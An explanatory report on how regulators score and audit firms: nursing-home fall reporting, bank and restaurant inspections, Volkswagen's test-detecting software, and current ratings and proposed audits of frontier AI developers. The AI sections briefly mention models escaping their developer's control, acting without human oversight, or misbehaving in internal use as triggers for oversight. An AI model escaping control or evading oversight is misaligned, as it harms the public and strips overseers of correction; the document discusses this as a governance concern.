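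None of these trials tested scoring itself. They randomised visits, auditors or the certainty of an audit, but not which firms got a score, how much each item counted, or whether the public saw the result. The trials' outcome measures were also limited. In Gujarat, the final survey covered the same pollutants that the auditors measured, so a plant that neglected some other kind of waste would not have looked any worse. The California study counted every kind of injury but, as Levine acknowledged, could not measure how the threat of an inspection affects firms that are not inspected.

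Olken's trial includes a small test of whether a checklist score tracks theft. Government auditors rated each village on its paperwork and on the physical state of the road, using a long checklist. In villages that scored one standard deviation better on paperwork, the share of spending that went missing was about 5.5 percentage points lower, while scores for the road had no detectable link to theft. In trucking, by contrast, records of licences and medical certificates predicted little. Paperwork may be more informative when the harm is theft, which has to be hidden in the accounts.

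To test the effect of scoring separately from that of inspection, a regulator would randomly assign firms to two groups, inspect both equally often, and attach scores and thresholds to only one. Regulators tend to launch such schemes everywhere at once, as the US government did with its nursing-home website, which leaves too few unscored firms for a comparison.

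## What independent records reveal about reported scores

Few regulators will run that trial. Comparing a firm's or an inspector's records with a source that neither controls costs less. If Calder Coatings logged two serious injuries last year and the local hospital treated nine of its workers for injuries on the job, the log is inaccurate.

Calder's managers might have hidden seven injuries or misunderstood the form, or the hospital might count injuries that Calder isn't required to log. Researchers therefore look for events that are hard to miss and that both sources should record.

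### Falls that nursing homes did not report

Both a nursing home and a hospital may record a resident's broken hip. The home must send CMS regular assessments of each resident, including any fall that caused a major injury, and CMS uses these reports to calculate part of the home's quality star rating. If the resident goes to hospital, the hospital also bills Medicare, and the home does not control what the bill contains.

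Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, matched the two sources for 2011 to 2015. They counted falls only among residents who went straight from a nursing home to hospital and returned to the same home within a day of discharge, so the home would almost certainly have known about the fall. They found 150,828 such falls, of which the homes had reported 57.5%.

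The published fall rates were a poor guide to how often residents fell. A home's rate in the hospital records had a correlation of 0.22 with its published rate and 0.05 with its overall star rating, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, CMS's parent department, later did a similar study. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (HHS OIG, 2025) covers 42,236 falls between July 2022 and June 2023. The unreported share, 43%, was almost the same as ten years earlier. Among long-stay residents it had dropped from 37% to 27%, although the two studies used slightly different methods.

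Nursing homes with the lowest published fall rates failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls found in hospital records, compared with about one-third at homes with the highest rates. One five-star home in New York reported three of its 13 falls in those records, and its published rate was 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%. Families who choose a home for its low fall rate may well be choosing one that underreports falls.

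Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, show how much difference reporting makes. They sorted homes by the share of long-stay residents' serious falls that they reported from 2011 to 2017:

| | Homes that reported less than half | Homes that reported at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of serious falls reported | 33% | 94% |
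| Hospital stays for serious falls per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Published fall rate | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Average quality stars | 3.69 | 3.52 |
| Average overall stars | 3.08 | 3.22 |

Residents of the two groups went to hospital after falls about equally often, but the honest or careful homes looked 40% worse on the public website. This had little effect on their star ratings because falls are only one of 15 quality measures. These homes also had better inspection and staffing ratings, which more than offset the effect.

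### Carelessness or concealment

The strongest evidence that homes hide falls is that they record most of the falls they can't be blamed for. Homes must also record on the same form whether a new resident fell in the month before arriving. Sanghavi and colleagues found that homes recorded 94% of those falls, even though staff had to learn about them from families or medical records.

Other patterns don't fit deliberate concealment so well:

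- Only long-stay residents' falls count towards the stars, yet in the inspector general's data homes missed 27% of those and 54% of short-stay residents' falls. A home that was protecting its stars would do the reverse. (CMS does publish a fall rate for short stays too, so homes have some reason to keep that one low.)
- Homes often recorded that a resident had fallen but not that the injury was major. Staff may have filled in the form before they heard the hospital's diagnosis, although CMS expects them to go back and correct it.
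- In 2011–2015 homes reported 59% of white residents' serious falls and 46% of other residents'. Every fall counts the same in the score, so the wish for a better score can't explain that gap.
- States where homes reported falls well tended to be worse at reporting pressure ulcers. If the cause were dishonest managers, one would expect them to shade both.

The inspector general did not investigate why homes left out falls. For-profit homes left out 45% of them, non-profits 39% and government homes 33%, which suggests that money is only part of the reason. Most of the gap is probably bad record-keeping, which homes have little reason to fix because fixing it would make them look worse. This has the same effect as gaming, since the score is better than the care. Good reporting is possible, as about 30% of homes were in the group that reported 94% of falls on average.

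### Stars that rose on the homes' own figures

The falls studies check one item, case by case. Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, tried to test the star ratings as a whole, using 1,219 California homes from 2009 to 2013, when homes reported their own staffing and quality figures. Over those years the share of homes with four or five quality stars rose from about 40% to 60%, and the share with four or five stars overall from 35% to 55%, while inspection stars did not change.

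Much of this pattern comes from how CMS grades inspections, so it is less damning than it looks. CMS grades on a curve within each state, so the share of homes with each number of inspection stars can't change much even if every home improves.

Han and colleagues have better evidence from the ratings of individual homes. In any one year, a home's inspection stars and self-reported stars had a correlation of only about 0.2. Good self-reported ratings also did not predict good inspections the following year (the correlation was −0.09). Some of this mismatch could be innocent, since a home can be well staffed and still have a dirty kitchen.

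They then compared the ratings with residents' complaints to the state. Homes with five stars overall averaged 2.4 complaints if they had earned five from the inspectors, and 4.1 if they had earned three and got the other two from their own figures. Homes with three inspection stars had between 3.9 and 4.9 complaints whatever their overall rating, so the extra stars didn't seem to mean better care. But complaints aren't fully independent of inspection stars. CMS counts the findings of complaint investigations in the inspection score, so inspection stars would track complaints better than overall stars do even if every home reported honestly.

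The financial evidence has a similar problem. Homes made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day at three stars and $16.88 at five, and homes that stood to earn more from extra stars did gain more of them. But a home with five inspection stars cannot rise, and a home with one can rise by only one star. So the homes that stand to earn the most from extra stars are largely those that the rules allow to gain the most stars.

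Finally, they estimated how many homes were inflating their ratings. They used a group of homes they assumed were honest to predict the highest rating that each other home could plausibly have, then flagged any home that beat its prediction. This flagged 6% of the yearly records outside the honest group, or 12.5% with a looser cut-off. According to HealthExec's *How nursing homes may be gaming Medicare star ratings*, Han and colleagues' journal version gives a range of 6% to 8.5% of homes. The predictions are based on traits such as a home's size and ownership, so the method will flag some unusually good homes and miss those that exaggerate only a little. The falls studies are much more convincing, and imply that inaccurate reporting is far more common than 6%.

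### How CMS responded

CMS acted first on staffing, switching to daily payroll records in April 2018. Until then, nursing homes reported their own staffing for the two weeks before an inspection, and nobody verified it. KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'* compared the two methods for more than 14,000 homes and found that seven in ten had lower staffing under the new one, with an average drop of 12%. Researchers from Harvard and Vanderbilt also found that 70% of homes had reported more staff than their payrolls showed, according to McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*.

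CMS discouraged the comparison because the two methods cover different periods and count hours differently, and a trade group likened it to comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius. The objection is reasonable, since homes often add staff when they expect inspectors, and even a truthful report on the two weeks before an inspection would overstate staffing for the rest of the year. But families who looked up the rating wanted to know how well staffed a home was the rest of the year.

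Many homes kept their stars despite better data because CMS ranked homes against each other. A fixed rule had more effect. In July 2018, CMS gave a one-star staffing rating to any home that had gone seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse or had not supplied payroll data CMS could verify. The rule applied to 1,387 of 15,616 homes, according to KFF Health News' *1,400 Nursing Homes Get Lower Medicare Ratings Because Of Staffing Concerns*. About half of them lost an overall star as a result, while 79 still had five stars overall.

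Payroll data also made adding staff during inspections nearly useless for raising a home's staffing stars. A home that has 6% more staff for a three-day inspection raises its average for a 90-day quarter by 0.2%. The payroll studies found that homes still add staff, so they must be doing it for the inspection itself.

CMS has been slower with the quality measures. Since 2016 it has used claims in several of them, including the one for antipsychotics. In May 2025 it held an expert panel on the falls measure because of "concerns regarding potential underreporting", according to its *NHQI Spotlights and Announcements*. The panel split evenly between two designs. One would use hospital claims only to correct the severity of falls that the home had reported. The other would also add falls that appear only in the claims. The first would be more lenient toward homes whose staff misjudged an injury,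 but it would miss any fall that a home did not report.

None of this has changed the star ratings. CMS has published a revised falls measure that draws on claims, but it is for a separate reporting programme that covers short Medicare stays. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Technical Specification for Updated SNF QRP Falls with Major Injury* notes that the falls measure used in the star ratings is unchanged, and LeadingAge Minnesota, an association of care providers, says CMS has given no date for changing it. CMS accepted both of HHS OIG's recommendations, but OIG still lists them as unimplemented and expects the next update in January 2027.

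Meanwhile, star ratings have come to matter more. In July 2026 CMS (2026) announced a new risk-based form of inspection for homes with good records, due to start in September, and about 12% of homes qualify at first. To qualify, a home must have five stars overall, have no recent citation for harming residents, and submit accurate data. The program depends heavily on that last condition, because in the inspector general's study five-star homes failed to report 45% of serious falls, a slightly higher share than one-star homes.

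### Examiners who rate the same bank differently

Replacing a firm's own figures with an inspector's helps only if inspectors agree about the same firm. American banking law provides a good test of this because federal and state examiners take turns examining state-chartered banks, on a schedule the banks can't influence, and both use the CAMELS ratings.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets and ratings of 3 or better between 1996 and 2010, though a co-author of the study said that including weaker banks didn't change the result.

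The banks' own accounts also showed more bad loans and lower profits under federal examiners. A change of examiner doesn't make borrowers stop paying, so the banks were probably reporting losses they had put off. A bank's reported figures therefore depend partly on who checks them.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which examiner is right. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks failed more often in states with more lenient supervisors, which suggests that the state examiners were too soft. But a weak local economy could explain both, since it causes banks to fail and gives state officials a reason to go easy on lenders. An early draft of the paper attributed some of the disagreement to the industry's influence over regulators. The published version puts more weight on how much attention each regulator pays to local economic conditions, and finds no support for the idea that state examiners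 are lenient with banks because they hope to work for one.

For a bank near a threshold, "well managed" status may depend on whose turn it is to examine the bank.

### Restaurant inspectors

The equivalent test for restaurants is to compare one inspection with the next. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) does this with more than 700,000 inspections from ten places, mainly New York and San Diego. In New York, a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean the restaurant would be later. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant got an A. Posted grades therefore told diners little in either city. Ho also found that New York's grading system drew inspectors away from more serious hazards, because they had to spend time on visits that settled grades.

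Some of the inconsistency in New York's scores may reflect real changes in conditions, since kitchens have good and bad days. Evidence from Florida better isolates the inspector's effect. Ginger Jin and Jungmin Lee studied restaurant inspections there between 2003 and 2010 and found that an inspector who was new to a restaurant reported about 13% to 18% more violations than one making a second visit. They attribute this partly to differences in strictness between inspectors and partly to new inspectors noticing what others had missed. Inspectors could also become more lenient with restaurants they know, which would produce much the same data.

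A difference of that size can change a grade. A New York restaurant that would get 12 points and an A from a familiar inspector would get about 14 points, which is in the B range, from one who recorded 15% more.

Inspectors' tiredness also affects scores. Ibanez and Toffel, whose work The Counter describes, found that health inspectors cite 3.2% fewer violations with each additional inspection in a day, which would come to about 12% fewer by the fifth. They suggest capping the number of inspections per day and leaving paperwork until the end of the shift, neither of which would cost much.

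These inspectors had nothing obvious to gain from a lenient report, but firms may also put pressure on them. Las Vegas inspectors add up demerits, but the public sees only a letter grade, so one more violation usually makes no difference to what customers see. Makofske (2022) points out in *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior* that this may encourage restaurants to lobby inspectors when the score is close to a cut-off. An owner who would get a worse grade with one more demerit has a strong reason to argue over a dirty shelf, and an inspector who has to come back next year has a reason to give in.

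As with the chimney readings in Gujarat, a cluster of scores just inside a cut-off would not prove this without a second, independent check.

### Cars built to pass the test

Firms cannot persuade a laboratory instrument to be lenient, but they can exploit the fact that the test is usually the same every time. The Volkswagen case is the clearest example.

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer had to show that it met pollution limits in a laboratory test. The car sat on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. The fixed pattern made results comparable between cars, but it also made the test easy to detect. Another sign of the test was that the steering wheel hardly moved while the wheels turned.

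Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that used steering, speed, running time and air pressure to detect emissions tests. During a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. Otherwise it cut them back, which saved fuel and spared parts of the exhaust system. According to the EPA, the cars then emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed Volkswagen's fraud while trying to show that diesels sold under America's strict limits were cleaner than Europe's. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University, who in 2013 put portable analysers in three diesel cars and drove them around California, and one as far as Seattle. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was mostly at or below the limit.

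This was hard to explain away. Both Volkswagens met the limit on the rollers at the California regulator's laboratory, so the cars weren't broken, and the BMW's results suggested that the portable equipment worked.

The measurements showed a gap but not its cause. After the engineers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted far too much. Regulators then threatened not to approve the next year's models, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had used software to cheat on emissions tests. The software was in about half a million cars in the US and about 11 million worldwide.

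The software responded to the test itself, so surprise visits would not have helped and regulators had to change the test. Within days of making the case public, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add driving patterns they could not predict. The European Union had been preparing on-road tests since 2011 and made them compulsory for new models from September 2017. A tester now drives the car on ordinary roads with a portable analyser, following any route within broad limits.

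Road tests are less exact than laboratory tests, because traffic, hills and weather change the same car's readings from drive to drive. Partly for that reason, the EU first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and tightened this to about 1.5 times from 2020. The road test also has published limits on conditions such as temperature, and a manufacturer could still tune a car to emit least within them. Since 2020, EU governments have also had to check cars already on the market, and the European Commission can fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

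### Shorter visits, random items

In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho similarly proposes that restaurant inspectors come more often, stay for less time, and check a random subset of items, with riskier items more likely to be chosen. His main aim is consistency, since inspectors who check a few easily measured things have less room to disagree. He also wants simpler score sheets, and ideally would have health departments run experiments to choose the items.

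Checking a random subset of items should make gaming harder, since an owner can't safely neglect anything that might be on the day's list. More visits also cover more days. A kitchen that is clean on 70% of days would pass a single inspection 70% of the time, but would have only a 24% chance of being clean on all four of its visits if inspectors came four times.

The proposal has several costs:

- Travel. If a full inspection takes an hour and the journey half an hour, one visit takes 90 minutes. Four visits of 15 minutes each take three hours. With the same staff, a city could check only half as many items in total.
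- Noise. A restaurant that draws fridge temperatures faces a harder test than one that draws floors and light fittings. A grade based on one short visit would be mostly luck, so a city would have to combine several before posting a letter.
- Hazards that aren't on the day's list. An inspector who sees a rat has to be able to act on it. Once she can add items, though, she has discretion again, and some inspectors will use it more than others.
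- What is easy to measure. If only those items can come up in the draw, the rest will never count, and owners will soon learn which they are.

The first two drawbacks are smaller where sites are close together, as in Manhattan, or where an inspector can check records remotely, and would be much larger for a rural factory. The third seems manageable if the extra findings lead to a repair order but don't change the score. The last is the most serious, because it brings back the problem of unchecked items. The random repeat readings in Gujarat were close to a trial of the idea, and they worked, but the engineers there could sample from everything the auditors measured.

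### How common cheating is

The engineers in West Virginia found cheating in two of the three cars they tested, which doesn't mean that two-thirds of all cars are rigged. People often make this kind of mistaken inference from scandals. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 firms cheat, and investigators follow up tips about 20 firms and catch 12. They have found cheating at 60% of the firms they investigated and 1.2% of all firms, but the true rate is 5%.

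Known cases can overstate or understate how common cheating is. Investigators look where they already suspect something, which makes cheating seem more common, but the most skilful cheats are never caught. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines settled charges with the US government similar to those later brought against Volkswagen, yet Volkswagen's software still went unnoticed for years.

A gap between test and road emissions does not prove fraud. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation compiled road tests of 15 modern diesel cars and found that their nitrogen oxide emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. Many manufacturers had designed their cars around the laboratory test, and the rules left them a lot of room to do so. It made little difference to people breathing the air whether a car had illegal software or was only designed to do well on the test.

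The falls studies avoid this problem because they start from every serious fall in the hospital records, whichever home it happened in. They give a real rate of missing reports, though some of those are honest mistakes. They also miss any fall that never led to a hospital bill. Homes decide whether to call an ambulance, so a fracture that a home treats itself and leaves off the form appears in neither record.

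To measure how common cheating is, a regulator has to check randomly chosen firms against evidence they can't influence, as the engineers in Gujarat did when they checked the auditors' readings. CMS has begun auditing the medical records of selected nursing homes, and these audits could show how common misreporting is if CMS picks the homes at random. But the homes write those records too, so CMS would still need to check them against the hospital bills.

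## How AI developers are rated now and what audits are proposed

Non-profits and academics already score frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These scorers have no power to enter a company's offices or demand its records, so they work from what companies publish and what companies choose to tell them. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits, and in 2026 members of Congress, the White House and one of the developers made their own audit proposals.

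### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, research papers and test results, and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in each domain, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their assessments on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The table shows the overall result and three of the six domains.

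| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
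| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The existential safety domain covers a company's plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. The panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

These are absolute scores, so in principle every company could get an A. The exact grades are less reliable than the broad ranking. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the last edition to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the seven experts agreed.

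The index mostly measures what companies write and disclose. Some indicators cover behaviour, such as how models do on four sets of safety tests and how a company handled serious incidents. But ten of the 37 are about information sharing, and eight of the nine companies scored higher in that domain than overall. One of those ten is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Four companies didn't, including all three that failed. Companies that refuse to answer questions about safety may well be worse at it, but the panel also had less evidence to give them credit for.

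### Scoring the promises

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, policies that describe how a company will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

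They also asked how well a company would do if it copied the best practice of every other company. For each criterion, they took the highest score that anyone had achieved, and then combined those scores:

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards against the risks | 21% | 54% |
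| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The governance gap looks like the easiest to close, since companies in other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on involving internal auditors. The gap in analysis is different because no company has a good method for others to copy. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity.

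Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute a specific judgment. They acknowledge that they scored documents rather than conduct, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company might ignore a thorough framework or act carefully despite having a poor one. The scores are from 2025, and several companies have since published fuller frameworks.

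Both ratings put Anthropic first, but they partly measure the same thing, which weakens the confirmation. The institute's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same headings as the four parts in this table.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much AI developers disclose. The average score in the 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. A company can disclose a great deal about a dangerous model, so a high score is not evidence of safety.

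No regulator has to act on any of these ratings. According to Stelling and colleagues, public assessments can still influence companies that worry about their reputation with regulators and potential hires.

### How sure an auditor can be

An auditor with access to a company's records could check whether it keeps its promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for such audits that would give every report one of four AI Assurance Levels. The level would indicate how far readers can rely on the audit, not how well the company did, so a company could fail an audit that has a high level.

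At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and can mainly speak about the properties of one particular system. As the level rises, they see more and take less on trust:

- Level 1 corresponds to the best outside assessments that now exist. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- At Level 2, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.
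- Level 3 would continue in the same direction, but is not yet technically or organisationally possible.
- At Level 4, which is not possible yet either, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

At the audit levels available today, a company trying to deceive its auditors might succeed. None of the five American inspection schemes attaches a label like this to its scores, so a trucking company's percentile looks the same whether it is based on three inspections or 500.

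The access Brundage and colleagues propose includes the inner workings of models, how the company trained them, what it uses its computers for, records of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. They want auditors to examine the whole company because a model can do damage before its release, for example if someone steals it or it misbehaves during internal use. Companies have good reasons to keep much of this information secret. One solution, common in other industries, is to let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

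They also propose that audit findings should expire when the facts behind them change. A finding about a model's behaviour could be out of date within days if the company updates the model, while a finding about how the company's board makes decisions might hold for much longer.

Brundage and colleagues want to stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors, require a waiting period before staff move between audit firms and developers, and find alternatives to developers paying for their own audits. They would also create a body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Some of the co-authors have an interest in the idea because they work for organisations that already test AI models or would probably sell such audits. This interest doesn't make their account of the current limits of audits less credible, since claiming that audits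 already catch deception would make them easier to sell.

### Illinois and checks against a company's own policy

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted laws on frontier AI. All three laws require companies to be open about their safety policies. The Illinois act, SB 315, goes further by requiring third-party audits of whether companies comply with those policies, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The act applies only to the very largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, which Transformer takes as a sign that they do not expect it to be a heavy burden.

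New York may follow, as a bill in its State Senate would have a third party verify that a developer complies with its own framework. The developer could hire anyone it is not affiliated with as the verifier.

Under this kind of audit, the company writes the items it is checked on. If its framework says that it "may consider" pausing development in some situation, an auditor will struggle to show that it broke the promise. Stelling and colleagues found such wording in most frameworks, often for the most important decisions.

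### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. It would create two kinds of check, and a developer's size over the past three years would determine which apply.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual audit of any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The developer would hire a third party to check whether it follows its own framework. It could pay the auditor, but the auditor would need relevant expertise and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would publish the report with sensitive parts removed, and send it to the Commerce Department, the U.S. Attorney General and any state attorneys general who had signed up to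 receive it. Violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million each per day.

The second check would apply to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. They would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the assessor could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate.

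The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if the model contributed to it by helping someone make a weapon, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

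A model with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage has an expected damage of $500 million, so it could pass if its expected benefits were $2 billion. The test allows more danger from more useful models. Many people would reject a 1% chance of a disaster on that scale whatever the benefits, especially if the benefits went to people other than those at risk. Both the benefits and the chance of disaster are hard to estimate, so assessors would have a lot of room for judgment.

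Wexcombe, a hypothetical developer large enough for both checks, promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before staff start using it. Last year it built 12 models and tested three of them only after staff had started using them. The annual auditor would report three broken promises, and Wexcombe could face fines. The verification organisation would ask whether the late tests left a serious risk, and might find Wexcombe's safeguards adequate if the three models were harmless. If Wexcombe had promised only to "consider" early testing, the annual auditor might find nothing wrong, but the verification organisation could still object.

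If a verification organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the company to stop developing, using or releasing the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, after which the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The company could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The company could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an order. For lesser problems, the verification organisation would prescribe corrections and check that the company made them.

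The company would choose and hire the verification organisation, and could prefer a lenient one. The bill guards against this in two ways. An applicant for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the government must revoke the licence if models that the organisation verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards. The organisation can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to carry out. This gives the organisation a reason to report problems even when its client would rather it didn't. The strength of that reason depends on whether anyone would find out about a missed problem before it did harm.

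Each applicant for a licence would also propose its own tests and measures, so two organisations might judge the same company differently, as federal and state examiners do with banks. The Commerce Department would limit these differences by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for audits, transparency and incident reporting. According to its summary, it was aimed at laws such as the one in Illinois. On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

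### Government testers and licences

Two newer proposals would give the government a bigger role. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them with the FRONTIER Act in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before their release and before the companies' own staff could use them. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve. Developers would be liable for harm to third parties from actions their models were not meant to take. The bill would also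 include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Under this draft, a developer could not choose a lenient auditor. The main drawback is that the government needs enough people who understand the most advanced models, which Brundage and colleagues give as a reason to rely on private auditors as well. Hashim and colleagues worry more about speed. The power to order an emergency halt would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

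Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies must for a new drug. Independent verification organisations would do the assessments, as under the FRONTIER Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, a company may release a model unless the government steps in, so a slow or unsure assessor would be more likely to delay a release under the MONITOR Act.

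Other Democrats have published frameworks that are not yet bills. Under Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards, and independent auditors would check that a developer meets them before it releases a model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies to get a federal charter, a system she modelled on the oversight of national banks. Executives would certify every quarter that their company was safe and complied with the law, and could be prosecuted for perjury if they lied. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that her framework does not define an AI company.

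### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each large developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This would rule out a bonus for a good report, but a developer could still hire a different evaluator the next year, which was the more common pressure on Gujarat's pollution auditors.

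An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, as under the FRONTIER Act. But the Commerce Department could not stop a model on its own. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and that all other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend the model. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation.

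Critics thought this was too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, was more positive. He agrees that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, but thinks it is better on audits because evaluators would work for a developer continuously and have clearer rights to information. He also sees a possible argument for the weaker shutdown power, since a president could abuse a strong one against a company he disliked.

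The disagreement is about who is more dangerous to trust. Having to persuade a judge protects companies from a hostile government, but the delay matters if a model is about to do harm.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline on 30 November proposing that independent evaluators work inside companies with "employee-like access" and that the government be able to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also wants companies to meet mandatory safety thresholds before they develop their models further.

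### The White House deadline

The audits that will probably start first are voluntary. On 29 September the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor, and board reviews. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that President Trump called the standards "morally binding", but nothing in the accord makes them legally binding.

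On 3 December, US officials met the signatories of the AI accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review whether they are following the accord.

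Each company will choose its own auditor. The auditors will start up to a month before the companies must settle the minimum standards for the controls. It is unclear who will read the reports. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the administration's AI task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government can still verify the results, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. If that happens, the public may learn less than it would under the FRONTIER Act, which requires a published report.

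### Verdicts instead of scores

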